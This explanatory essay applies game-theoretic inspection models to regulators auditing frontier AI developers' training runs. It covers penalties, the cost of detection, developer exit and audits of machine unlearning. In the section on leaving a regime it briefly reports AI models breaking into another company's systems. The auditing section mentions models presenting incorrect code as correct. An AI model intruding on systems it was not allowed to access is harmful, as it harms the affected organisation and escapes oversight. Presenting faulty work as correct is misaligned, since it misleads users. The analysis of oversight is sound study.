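# Paying for a higher chance of detection: how audit intensity affects frontier AI developers' compliance

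## The inspection game between a regulator and a developer

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party can gain by breaking a rule and another can check, at a cost, whether the first has followed it. Researchers have used such games to study tax audits, fare evasion, pollution control and arms treaties. Here the first party is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the second is a public regulator.

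The rules concern training runs. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes a model, together with its data, code, logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way). A developer commits a violation when it breaks a rule about a run, for example by skipping a safety step that the law requires or by never declaring the run. Without an inspection, the regulator learns only what the developer chooses to report. To learn more, it must pay for an inspection, and the developer knows this when it decides whether to comply.

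The study of inspection games grew out of the Cold War. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line under a production limit or earth tremors under a nuclear test ban. According to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field later spread from disarmament to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. Dresher also noted that the inspected party may tamper with the population from which the inspector draws samples. Tampering is an obvious worry for training runs, because the developer keeps the records, but the basic game leaves it out and so does this section.

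### The payoffs

For a single training run, the developer chooses whether to comply or violate, and the regulator chooses whether to inspect. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own.

A few numbers, in millions of dollars, describe what each side stands to gain or lose. They are illustrative round figures, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and do not come from any company's or agency's accounts.

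- The developer gains g = 100 from a violation that the regulator does not detect. The gain could be computing time saved, or an earlier release.
- It loses f = 300 if the regulator catches it. This is a net figure, after subtracting whatever the violation earned.
- An undetected violation does harm that the regulator values at h = 100.
- If the regulator catches the violation, harm of d = 20 remains. Catching it therefore saves h − d = 80.
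- An inspection costs the regulator c = 8, whether or not it finds anything.

We assume for now that an inspection always uncovers any violation, and that the regulator can sanction the developer only after finding one. Each cell of the table lists the developer's payoff first and the regulator's second.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0, −8 | 0, 0 |
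| Developer violates | −300, −28 | 100, −100 |

The −28 is the sum of the remaining harm, 20, and the cost of the inspection, 8. This assumes that the developer's fine does not affect the regulator's payoff, and much of the later analysis depends on that assumption.

### Solving the game

The standard solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither party could do better by changing only its own. No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium in this game. If the developer always complies, the regulator wastes 8 on every inspection and should stop. Once it stops, the developer can make 100 by violating. If the developer always violates, inspecting is worth the cost of 8 to the regulator. Once the regulator always inspects, the developer should comply, which returns the game to the first case. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) states the general condition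 that the inspector prefers to inspect only if the other party violates, and the inspected party prefers to violate only if it is not inspected.

In equilibrium, the regulator and the developer each play a mixed strategy, which means they choose among their actions at random with set probabilities. The violation rate can also describe the share of developers in a population that violate, or a regulator's well-founded uncertainty about the one developer it faces, so the equilibrium makes sense even if no company literally randomizes.

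A party will only randomise between two actions if both are worth the same to it. That fact is enough to solve the game. Let q be the probability that the regulator inspects. Violating is then worth

−300q + 100(1 − q)

to the developer, and complying is worth 0. The two are equal when q = 100/400, or 25%. In symbols this is g/(g + f), the deterrence threshold. If the chance of getting caught is above the threshold, violating loses money on average, and below the threshold it pays.

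Let v be the probability that the developer violates. The regulator expects to lose 100v if it does not inspect and 20v + 8 if it does. These losses are equal when v = 8/80, or 10%, and in general when v = c/(h − d).

So the regulator inspects a quarter of all runs and the developer violates in a tenth of them. One run in forty contains a violation that the regulator catches, and three in forty contain one that it misses. The regulator's expected loss is 10 per run, of which 2 is spent on inspections and 8 is harm. The developer's expected payoff is zero, the same as if it always complied.

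The regulator's inspection rate depends only on the developer's payoffs, g and f, and the developer's violation rate depends only on the regulator's payoffs, c, h and d. This is because each side's equilibrium probabilities must keep the other side indifferent between its options, so they depend on the other side's payoffs.

Dresher's original game adds a budget of inspections. In von Stengel's description, the inspector spreads a given number of inspections over a larger number of periods, while the inspected party counts the visits and violates at most once. The smallest case has two training runs and one inspection. Suppose the developer gets 1 for an undetected violation and −1 for a detected one, and the regulator's payoffs are the reverse. If the regulator always inspects the same run, the developer can safely violate in the other. The solution is to inspect the first run with probability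 one third and otherwise save the inspection for the second. The regulator is more likely to wait because using the inspection on the first run leaves the developer free to violate in the second, whereas an unused inspection still protects the run to come.

### Inspection is one thing, detection another

In the game so far, an inspection always finds the violation. Real inspections can miss it, so the inspection probability, which is the chance that the regulator examines a given run, differs from the detection probability, which is the chance that it correctly finds a violation.

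In *Inspection and crime prevention*, Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) use λ for the probability that an inspection catches a violator. In the notation used here, their equilibrium inspection rate is g/(λ(g + f)). Multiplying this rate by λ gives the detection probability, which is again g/(g + f). The deterrence threshold therefore applies to the probability of detection. If inspections catch a violator half the time, the regulator has to inspect 50% of runs to produce the same 25% chance of detection.

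Unreliable inspections also lead the developer to violate more often. With the payoffs above, the violation rate becomes c/(λ(h − d)), which is 20% at λ = 0.5, double the earlier rate. A visit to a violating developer now saves the regulator half as much on average, so violations must be twice as frequent for visits to be worthwhile.

Inspections cannot deter violations when λ is too low. If λ is 0.2, a regulator that inspects every run detects violations with probability 20%, which is below the threshold. The developer's expected gain from violating is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so it always violates, even though the quoted audit rate would be 100%.

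Inspections can also raise false alarms. *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002) covers both these and missed violations. If a false alarm led to a sanction, compliance would be less attractive, because an honest developer would sometimes be sanctioned too. The game here allows sanctions only after a true finding, so this cannot happen.

### The paradox of penalties

If a legislature decides that a 10% violation rate is too high and triples the developer's loss from 300 to 900, violations do not fall in equilibrium.

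| | f = 300 | f = 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection probability | 25% | 10% |
| Violation rate | 10% | 10% |
| Runs with an undetected violation | 7.5% | 9% |
| Regulator's spending per run | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Expected harm per run | 8.0 | 9.2 |

The deterrence threshold drops to 100/1,000, so the regulator needs far fewer inspections to keep the developer indifferent. The violation rate, c/(h − d), does not change because it does not depend on f. Harm rises because the regulator catches fewer violations. The extra harm exactly offsets the savings on inspections, so the regulator still loses 10 per run.

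The parties might reach this outcome in stages. Just after the penalty increase, the regulator is still inspecting a quarter of runs, so a violation is worth 75 − 225 = −150 to the developer, which stops violating. The inspectors then find nothing for months, at 8 million a visit, and someone cuts the budget. Once the inspection rate falls below 10%, violating pays again, and violations return until inspecting is worth the money. In this account, the higher penalty deters violations at first, but the regulator's response to that success undoes the effect.

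The argument comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, whose *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) compares a person without an umbrella deciding whether to go out with a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed. The two decisions differ because police react to speeding, while rain does not react to umbrellas. Tsebelis calls treating the second decision like the first the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", and finds examples of it in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organisations. A follow-up, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), states the conclusion in its title, and laboratory experiments have since tested the prediction.

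Penalties do not directly change the violation rate, which depends only on the regulator's payoffs. Halving the cost of an inspection to 4 lowers the rate to 5%, and it falls further if early detection prevents more of the harm. Raising the developer's temptation has no effect on the rate. With g at 300 and f back at its original 300, the regulator inspects half of all runs and the developer still violates in a tenth of them. A large penalty could even increase violations. If a developer facing a loss of 900 fought every inspection in court and so raised the cost of an inspection from 8 to 12, the violation rate would rise to 15%.

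### Becker's fixed detection rate

The view that Tsebelis attacked comes from the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats offending as an ordinary economic choice, in which a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of the alternatives. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction p, the punishment f and other influences such as legal income, and it falls when either p or f rises.

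If the detection probability stays at 20%, a violation at f = 300 is worth 80 − 60 = 20 to the developer, so it violates. Tripling the penalty to f = 900 lowers that value to 80 − 180 = −100, so the developer complies, as the legislature hoped.

The developer reasons the same way in both models, but the models differ in how the detection rate is set. In Becker's model, society chooses both p and f to minimise the total cost of offences, enforcement and punishment. The offender takes the detection rate as fixed, and the model has no enforcer who sees that nobody is offending and cuts enforcement to save money.

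This matters for policy because Becker's framework suggests that severe penalties save money. If offenders are neutral about risk, they respond only to the product of p and f, so society can lower p towards zero, raise f to match, and spend less on police and courts without any increase in crime. (Becker saw limits to this, for example that offenders may like risk or that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme.) In the inspection game, the regulator also saves money on inspections, but violations continue.

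Becker reports a widespread belief among people with judicial experience that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and infers that offenders must prefer risk. The inspection game offers another explanation, that severity may seem to deter less because inspectors check less often when penalties rise. To tell these explanations apart, a comparison of places with high and low penalties would need to hold the inspection rate constant.

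### How far the paradox reaches

The paradox is mathematically correct. Its critics question whether real enforcement resembles the game, and several of their objections are damaging.

The paradox that larger fines don't reduce violations holds only if the regulator gains nothing from them, in revenue or prestige. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector keeps the fine f, and the violation rate becomes c/(λ(g + f)). Suppose an inspection costs 8 (c) and always detects a violation (λ = 1), and each violation gains the violator 100 (g) and loses the inspector the same amount. The violation rate is then 2% when the fine is 300 and 0.8% when it is 900. A larger fine makes inspecting more lucrative, so inspections are worthwhile at a lower violation rate. The condition that the regulator gains nothing may roughly hold for an agency whose fines go to the treasury, and much less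 so for one whose leaders build their reputations on record penalties.

In the most general reply, *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) found that the result fails altogether if the policy-maker moves first. A regulator that can commit in advance to an inspection rate does not have to reduce enforcement when violations fall. They also showed that when both sides move at once, the result holds only if the changes in payoffs are sufficiently small and the available policies come in discrete steps.

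The unreliable inspections described earlier show why the size of the change matters. With λ = 0.2 and f = 300, the developer violates every time. Raising f to 900 lowers the threshold to 10%, which the regulator can now reach by inspecting half of all runs, and the violation rate drops from 100% to 50%. Raising f again, to 1,900, brings back the paradox, as inspections fall to a quarter of runs and violations stay at 50%. So where existing penalties are too low for any feasible inspection rate to deter violations, increasing them reduces violations up to a point. This case seems more relevant to a regulator that is new to inspecting training runs and not yet good at it.

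*Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) breaks the payoffs of Tsebelis's game into their components and rebuilds them from the findings of earlier studies. In the rebuilt game, the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. But this is evidence about ordinary crime, and the payoffs should not be applied to a company deciding how to train a model.

The regulator and developer may never reach the equilibrium. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) set up almost the same game inside the training of AI systems. One model, the solver, produces answers, and another, the auditor, decides whether to have them checked. As before, the equilibrium share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, and the penalty on the solver affects only how often the auditor checks. But they note that this equilibrium is generally not stable for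 systems that adjust gradually, so they kept changing the rewards during training. In their coding experiments, this cut hallucinations (here, incorrect code offered as if it were correct) by as much as 52% compared with the best baseline. That figure doesn't carry over to companies, because the players are AI models and a legislature cannot rewrite its penalties every few minutes, but the instability might. If a regulator and a developer each react to the other's recent conduct, they could cycle between quiet years with budget cuts and a scandal followed by a crackdown, and the 10% would at best describe an average.

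The remaining assumption, and the least realistic, is that inspection comes in discrete steps: the regulator in this game either carries out a complete inspection for 8 million or does not inspect at all. An actual agency can send two people for a day or twenty for a month. When the regulator can vary the chance of detection gradually, at a price that climbs as the chance improves, the violation rate again depends on the penalty.

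## Paying for a higher chance of finding out

A regulator that can pay for small increases in the chance of detection has to decide how much to buy. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) solves this problem for a broad class of two-player games, called oracle games. Its examples are abstract payoff tables that don't model regulators or AI companies.

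In an oracle game, player A can pay an outside party, the oracle, for a chance to learn what player B has done. If A pays x, the oracle answers with probability I(x) and otherwise stays silent. Its answers are always true, and A can tell an answer from silence, so A never acts on false information. Young and Belmonte compare this to a firm that hires spies to steal a competitor's files. The spies cost money even if they fail, but any files they bring back are unlikely to be fake.

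For a regulator, x is the audit's budget, and an answer is a finding that the developer did or did not comply. A regulator whose audit produces no answer knows that it has learned nothing. This differs slightly from the unreliable inspections described earlier, where a missed violation looked the same as a clean run.

### How much to buy

The game runs as follows.

1. A chooses the payment x, which B does not see.
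2. A settles on a tentative move, to use if no answer comes.
3. B chooses its action. It knows how good the oracle is, but not whether the oracle will answer this time.
4. If the oracle answers, A drops the tentative move and makes the best reply to what B did. If not, A makes the tentative move. The payment is gone either way.

Let E_r be A's expected payoff when an answer comes and E_n its expected payoff when none does. Before the game, A expects

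(1 − I)·E_n + I·E_r − x.

The value of information is V = E_r − E_n, the amount A gains by having an answer instead of silence. If I'(x) is the slope of the detection curve, meaning the extra chance of an answer that one more unit of money buys, then A should keep spending until

V·I'(x) = 1.

Suppose V is 16 million dollars. If spending another million would raise the chance of an answer by ten percentage points, the expected gain is 1.6 million, so the million is worth spending. If it would raise the chance by only five points, the expected gain is 0.8 million, and A should keep the money.

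V is never negative, since knowing B's action cannot make A's best reply worse. But V is zero whenever B's action is certain, because A then has nothing to learn. Most of the regulator's difficulties described below come from this.

The spending rule needs the curve of detection against spending to flatten out, so that each extra point of detection costs more than the last. Young and Belmonte show that it is safe to assume the curve never gets steeper. Nobody pays more for a lower chance of detection, and a buyer whose initial spending would not improve detection can spend nothing on some occasions and a large sum on others. For instance, an agency whose first 5 million goes on security clearances would do better to audit a few runs thoroughly than to half-audit all of them. If it does this, its average chance of detection rises in proportion to its average spending.

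### An example with two actions each

The paper's first example is a guessing game in which A wants to match B's choice and B wants to avoid a match. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| A2 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

Without an oracle, each player picks its first option with probability 2/3, and A earns 2/3 on average. If A always knew B's choice, it would earn 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, or 4/3 on average. The value of information is therefore 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3, and A should buy until I'(x) = 3/2.

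If the curve is I(x) = √(x+1) − 1, its slope is 1/2 at x = 0 and falls from there, so even the first small amount of information costs more than it is worth. A buys none, and the game proceeds as before.

With I(x) = √x, information is cheaper. The slope reaches 3/2 at x = 1/9, where the chance of an answer is one third. B is no more careful than before and still plays B1 two thirds of the time, but A now makes A1 its tentative move five times in six instead of two times in three. B2 is the choice that hurts B most when A finds out, so the oracle's answers discourage it. If A kept its tentative move as it was, B would stop choosing B2 altogether, A could predict B's choice, and A would have no reason to pay for information.

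With I(x) = 2√x, A can spend even less for the same chance of an answer. Once that chance reaches one half, A's tentative move is always A1, so A can't adjust it any further. If A bought more information, B would lose more than 1 on average by choosing B2, but never more than 1 by choosing B1. B would therefore never choose B2, and the information would again be worthless. So A stops at exactly one half, spending only 1/16, and B's behavior now does change, with B choosing B2 one time in eight instead of one in three.

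Young and Belmonte call a point like this a node, a level of I at which one of B's actions becomes dominated, meaning that B has an alternative that does at least as well whatever A does. (An action can also stop being dominated at a node, though not in the games here.) They prove that, in games with a single equilibrium, B's behaviour does not change between nodes. As information gets cheaper, A first buys more while B behaves as before. At a node, A stops buying more and B moves away from the riskier action.

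Games with more actions can have several nodes. In the paper's second example, B has three options, which lose it 1, 2 and 4 if A finds out. The curve is I(x) = √(kx), where a higher k means cheaper information. As k rises, A buys more information until the chance of an answer is one fifth, then holds it there while B gives up the option that risks a loss of 4. Once that option is gone, A buys more again until the chance is one half, and B starts to give up the option that risks a loss of 2. Something similar would hold for a developer with several ways to break the rules. A violation that gains 50 if undetected and loses 450 if caught is unprofitable once the chance of detection passes 10%, while one that gains 100 or loses 300 can stay profitable up to 25%.

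### A regulator that can act on suspicion

The analysis below applies Young and Belmonte's model to regulation, which they do not discuss. It keeps the payoffs of the inspection game (g = 100, f = 300, h = 100 and d = 20, in millions of dollars).

In the inspection game, the regulator could sanction the developer only after finding a violation. Now it can also act without finding one, for example by ordering the developer to halt a run on suspicion. If the developer was innocent, the developer loses w = 40 from the delay and the regulator loses e = 20 from legal costs and reduced credibility. If the developer was guilty, acting on suspicion works as well as acting on evidence. This assumption favors the regulator, since a court might well overturn an order based only on suspicion.

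Each cell lists the developer's payoff first, leaving out the cost of the audit.

| | Regulator acts | Regulator does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | −40, −20 | 0, 0 |
| Developer violates | −300, −20 | 100, −100 |

Without audits, the regulator loses 20 if it acts, whether or not the developer is guilty, and an average of 100v if it does nothing, where v is the violation rate. These losses are equal when v = 20%, or in general when v = e/(e + h − d). The regulator acts on 27.8% of runs (100/360), which leaves the developer indifferent between complying and violating.

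With an answer from the oracle, the regulator leaves innocent developers alone and acts against guilty ones, which costs it 20 × 20% = 4 on average. Without an answer, it loses 20. An answer is therefore worth 16, so the regulator keeps spending until the slope of the detection curve is 1/16, where another million raises the chance of detection by 6.25 percentage points.

If information is so expensive that the first million buys less than this, the regulator buys none. It then relies on suspicion alone, and the violation rate stays at 20%.

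If information is somewhat cheaper, the regulator buys some, but the developer violates just as often as before. The violation rate has to leave the regulator indifferent between acting and not acting when it gets no answer, and that comparison doesn't depend on the chance of getting one. Instead, the regulator acts less often without evidence. At a detection probability of I, it acts on suspicion in (100 − 400I)/360 of all runs, which falls from 27.8% at I = 0 to zero at I = 0.25.

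That 0.25 is the deterrence threshold of the inspection game, g/(g + f), and in the oracle game the regulator never buys a higher chance of detection than this. Above it, violating loses money on average even if the regulator never acts on suspicion, so the developer would always comply and the regulator would have no reason to pay for an audit. Once purchases reach 0.25, making information cheaper finally lowers the violation rate. Since the regulator no longer acts without evidence, an answer is useful to it only when there is a violation to stop, so V is 80v. Setting 80v·I'(x) = 1 gives the violation rate.

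With the curve I(x) = √(kx), the slope is k/(2I). While the violation rate is 20%, the rule 16k/(2I) = 1 gives I = 8k, which reaches 0.25 at k = 0.03125. For larger k, I stays at 0.25 and the violation rate is v = 1/(160k). The curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the regulator always buys at least a little. The first row of the table describes a regulator with no oracle.

| k | Detection probability | Payment per run | Runs with action on suspicion | Violation rate | Regulator's total loss per run |
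|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oracle | 0 | 0 | 27.8% | 20% | 20 |
| 0.015625 | 12.5% | 1 | 13.9% | 20% | 19 |
| 0.03125 | 25% | 2 | 0 | 20% | 18 |
| 0.0625 | 25% | 1 | 0 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.125 | 25% | 0.5 | 0 | 5% | 4.5 |

At k = 0.0625, for instance, a 25% chance of detection costs 1 million and a 50% chance costs 4 million. These values of k are invented. Nobody seems to have estimated such a curve for training runs.

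In the upper rows, the regulator's spending on audits rises from nothing to 2 million per run, but the developer violates exactly as often as before. The spending does help innocent developers, who no longer face orders based on suspicion. The developer's average loss from taking part falls from 11.1 to zero.

In the lower rows, the regulator's budget is a misleading measure of its performance. From k = 0.03125 to k = 0.125, spending and violations both fall by three quarters, while the detection probability stays the same. The cost of slightly raising that probability has changed, but this cost appears in neither the agency's accounts nor its audit statistics.

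The violation rate v falls to 0.6% at k = 1, but it never reaches zero, however cheap information becomes, because audits are worth their cost only if some violations remain. If the developer were certain to comply, the regulator would learn nothing from an audit and would stop paying for it. The developer could then violate safely unless the regulator went back to acting on suspicion. A regulator that could commit to keep paying for audits would avoid this problem.

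Many regulators have no power to act on suspicion. With these payoffs, lacking that power matters only when information is expensive. When k is below 0.00625, such a regulator cannot profitably buy enough detection to deter anyone, so there is a violation in every run. Above that point, the violation rate falls along the same curve, 1/(160k). At k = 0.015625 it is 40%, double the rate in the table, and from k = 0.03125 onwards the two regulators get identical results.

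### The penalty matters again

In the inspection game, tripling the penalty did nothing to the violation rate. To see what it does here, it helps to write the violation rate in the cheap range as

v = (price of the last bit of detection)/(h − d),

where the price is 1/I'(x), the cost per unit of probability at the level the regulator buys. An inspection that costs 8 million and always succeeds is the special case in which this price is 8 at every level, so that v = 8/80 = 10%, as before.

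With the curve √(kx), the price is 2I/k, which rises with I. At k = 0.0625 and a penalty of 300, the regulator buys detection up to 25%, where the price is 8, and the violation rate is 10%. If the legislature raises the penalty to 900, the node falls to 100/1,000, so the regulator has to buy only a 10% chance of detection, where the price is 3.2. The violation rate falls to 4%, and the regulator's total loss per run falls from 9 to 3.84.

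So the paradox of penalties depends on a fixed price per audit. If the price instead rises with the number of audits, a regulator that audits less also pays less for its last audit, so auditing stays worthwhile at a lower violation rate.

The developer's violation rate also depends on how much it gains from an undetected violation, unlike in the inspection game. If that gain triples to 300 while the penalty stays at 300, the developer violates in 20% of runs instead of 10%.

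The paradox still holds when information is expensive. At k = 0.01, the regulator pays for an 8% chance of detection, and the violation rate stays at 20% for every penalty up to 1,150. Within that range, a higher penalty only reduces how often the regulator acts on suspicion.

### When the purchased signal can be wrong

Economists had already modelled buying information about an opponent. In *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004), one player can buy a signal about the other's decisions. The signal always arrives but may be false, and paying more makes it more reliable.

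They found that in games where each player has two actions, the cost of information determines whether the spy buys any but not how much, except in some degenerate games. They also found that the spy treats the signal as certain, even though it is sometimes wrong. This is consistent with the first finding, because if the spy always follows the signal, its error rates alone must keep the other player indifferent, and that player's payoffs determine which error rates do so.

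Young and Belmonte contrast this with their own model, in which purchases grow smoothly as information gets cheaper, until they reach a node. The contrast is weaker at the node, where the regulator also buys a fixed amount (25% in the example) at every price below a certain level and acts only on what it finds. The models differ mainly when information is fairly expensive for the regulator. It then buys a little in an oracle game, but the full amount or nothing in a game with noisy signals.

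The right way to model an audit depends on how the audit fails. If inspectors ask for training logs and do not get them in time, they know they have no answer, as in an oracle game. If a statistical test on an AI model gives the wrong result, they have a noisy signal. A developer that can tamper with the records creates a further problem, because the errors are no longer random.

Solan and Yariv also considered the chain-store game, in which a newcomer decides whether to enter a market and the established firm decides whether to accommodate it or fight. The newcomer spies only if the established firm would benefit from being able to commit to a response in advance. In the working-paper version, *Games with Espionage* (1998), they found that when spying is cheap enough, some established firms fight and others accommodate. Being spied on can help a firm that wants others to know its plans.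 Similarly, an accurate audit helps an honest developer by protecting it from orders based on suspicion.

### A developer that can leave

So far we have assumed that the developer must carry out its training run under the regulator's oversight. It might instead cancel the run, move it to another country or, if the regime is voluntary, decline to join. Young and Belmonte give an example of the effect an exit can have under the heading "Harmful Information".

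In another guessing game, A earns 4 for guessing B's choice and nothing otherwise. B loses 1 if A guesses right and earns 2 if A guesses wrong, but B can refuse to play, in which case both get zero. Without an oracle, each player in effect tosses a coin. A expects 2 and B expects 1/2, so B plays. If A always knew B's choice, B would refuse, and A would get nothing.

In between, A benefits from some information but is hurt by too much. With I(x) = √(kx), A's expected payoff is 2 + k until it peaks at about 2.33 when k = 1/3. At that point the chance of an answer is one third, and B gains nothing from playing. If information gets any cheaper (k above 1/3), B sometimes refuses to play. A's payoff is then 7/(9k), which drops below the original 2 at about k = 0.39. At k = 1, B refuses two times in three and A's payoff is only 0.78. A would like to promise to look less closely, but B has no reason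 to believe that promise.

The harm arises in this game because B plays only in the hope of going undetected and A loses something when B leaves. A regulator should ask whether both conditions hold in its own situation.

The hope of going undetected determines whether a developer goes ahead with a run only if complying with the rules would cost more than the run is worth. Such a developer cancels the run once the chance of detection is high enough. In the payoffs used above, the regulator's loss is zero whether a run is cancelled or compliant, so deterring this developer counts as a success. A government that also wants the model's economic benefits would prefer compliance to cancellation.

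Relocation is worse, because the harm may continue without any oversight. Suppose the regulator loses an average of 60 on each relocated run, and a more intrusive kind of audit would raise k from 0.0625 to 0.125, reducing the regulator's loss from 9 to 4.5 per run. Some developers would leave to protect their trade secrets, and if more than about 8% of runs moved abroad, the regulator would be worse off. The oracle game leaves out this drawback, because A's learning what B did does not in itself harm B.

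In a voluntary regime, an honest developer joins if the benefits of membership exceed the cost of complying plus the expected loss from mistaken sanctions. Suppose membership is worth 60, compliance costs 20, an honest member has a 5% chance of a mistaken sanction, and any sanction takes S from the developer. An honest developer then joins if 0.05S is below 40, so S must be under 800. Suppose also that a secret violation gains 100 and raises the chance of a sanction to 25%. Members then comply only if the expected loss from the extra 20 percentage points of risk exceeds 100, so S must be over 500. A penalty between 500 and 800 meets both conditions. If violators faced only a 15% chance of a sanction, S would have to exceed 1,000, and no penalty could both attract honest developers and deter violations.

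Better detection solves that problem, but a larger penalty does not, because honest members also face the penalty when the regulator makes a mistake. An accurate audit only burdens them with the nuisance of hosting it. The condition for joining also gets easier to meet as more rivals join, if membership is worth more when the regime covers most of the industry.

Exit is a real possibility. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists legal and regulatory concerns among the reasons organisations abandon AI systems or never develop them. These concerns include "regulatory flight", in which an organisation chooses not to develop a technology in a region with stricter rules.

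The best data are on model releases and come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. According to Figueiredo (2026), writing for the news service MLex, 11% of the models reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% in the UK. The main regulatory barrier was the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, though they warned that its enforcement might. So frontier developers do hold products back from a market because of its rules, but the study did not examine where companies train their models or how they respond to a higher chance of detection.

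The law can also make it harder to leave a regime. The AI Act's recitals, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), extend it to companies established elsewhere if their systems' output is "intended to be used in the Union". A developer that still wants European customers therefore gains little by moving a training run abroad. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases, so keeping a model in-house may not avoid the Act either. This question became pressing after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and OpenAI reported that a model it used only internally had played the broadest confirmed role. Few developers will leave a regime to avoid an audit if leaving means giving up the European market.

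### Auditing whether a model has forgotten

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI case in which the auditor chooses how intensively to inspect. Privacy laws in the EU and China give people a right to have their personal data deleted. Deleting the stored data does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, and retraining a large model from scratch is expensive. Machine unlearning is a set of cheaper methods for approximately removing that influence. It tends to make the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to do it badly.

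The company chooses ε, a measure of how much influence the deleted data might still have. At ε = 0 the data have left no trace, and higher values mean sloppier unlearning. The auditor chooses m, the number of independent tests to run, each at a cost of c. One failed test is enough to establish non-compliance, and the company must then pay a fine p and unlearn the data properly. In the simplest version, the chance of detection is

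1 − exp(−mε).

Two tests detect a company at ε = 0.5 with probability 63% and a company at ε = 0.1 with probability 18%. The chance of an answer therefore depends on how badly the company has behaved as well as on the payment, whereas in an oracle game it depends only on the payment.

The auditor receives the fines, so it adds tests until the last one brings in no more than it costs. This is the rule V·I'(x) = 1 with fines in place of prevented harm. At c = 1 and p = 20, the auditor's best reply to a company at ε = 0.1 is to run about 6.9 tests on average, which gives a 50% chance of detection. Against a company with a more blatant violation, at ε = 0.5, it runs only 4.6 tests and detects the violation 90% of the time.

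This leads to what Lin and colleagues call the unlearning audit paradox. As people request the deletion of a larger share of the training data, unlearning hurts the model more and the company does it less thoroughly. If the fine is high, the auditor at first runs more tests, but past a certain share it runs fewer, because the worse violations are easier to detect. In their simulations with a fine of 30, the auditor began cutting back when requests covered 3.7% of the data. They calibrated the simulations on a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters, so the percentages are not estimates for frontier models.

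Higher fines improve compliance in this game, though with diminishing returns. In the simulations, most of the improvement came before the fine reached about twice the cost of a single test. This result agrees with the oracle game and not with Tsebelis, but the auditor's income from fines would by itself be enough to weaken the paradox of penalties.

Lin and colleagues also compare secret audit plans with published ones. An auditor that announces the number of tests in advance always does better by its own measure, which combines fine revenue, testing costs and compliance. But if it puts enough weight on revenue, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company is less thorough in unlearning the data that people asked it to delete.

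Lin and colleagues then compare the model with actual practice. European regulators rarely impose fines (in 1.3% of investigations between 2018 and 2023), deletion requests are relatively few, and countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden have stepped up audits. China has steeper fines, and its 2025 rules call for less frequent audits of how companies handle personal information. The model predicts this pattern, though they claim only that the two are qualitatively consistent. The evidence is weak because they expect a high volume of requests in China but did not count them, and because the two jurisdictions differ in so many other ways that many explanations could fit.

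## What happened when inspection rates were raised

Europe and China differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what audits do. Experiments can show this better, because the researcher changes only the penalty or the chance of detection. Nobody appears to have run one on frontier developers or otherwise measured how they respond to audit rates. The subjects so far have been students, factories and AI agents, so the results apply to developers only by analogy.

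### Theft in the laboratory

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes a laboratory experiment at the University of Leipzig that closely resembled the inspection game. The 196 subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half became inspectors, for 30 rounds. In each round, subjects were placed in new groups of four, with two potential thieves who could steal from each other and an inspector for each of them. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. Inspectors could spend 5 points to find out what their assigned subject had done, and earned 10 if they uncovered a theft. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low penalty and others with the high one, so that the effect of practice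 would not be mistaken for an effect of punishment.

In equilibrium, inspectors should inspect 83% of the time when the penalty for theft is 6 and 20% of the time when it is 25. Theft should stay at 50% at both penalties, because an inspector who pays 5 to inspect and receives 10 for catching a thief breaks even when half the people steal. The inspector's reward does not depend on the penalty, so this is a fair test of the paradox of penalties.

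Inspectors looked less often when the penalty was high, but the change was smaller than the theory requires. They looked less than 83% of the time with the low penalty and more than 20% of the time with the high one. Theft also fell, contrary to the theory. People stole more than half the time with the low penalty and less than half the time with the high one, and the odds of a theft dropped by about two thirds.

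At the high penalty, stealing loses money on average whenever the inspection rate exceeds 20%. The actual rate was above that, so potential thieves had good reason to steal less, much as in Becker's model, where the offender takes the detection rate as given. The inspectors were the ones who departed from the theory, because they didn't cut inspections enough to make theft profitable again.

Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limited rationality. They simulated agents that misjudged how often others stole or inspected, and agents whose choices were partly random, and concluded that people have both limitations. The length of the experiment may also matter. Each penalty lasted 15 rounds, and inspectors need time to notice that they are finding fewer thefts. A public agency could take years to cut its inspections after a penalty increase, and the higher penalty would deter violations in the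 meantime.

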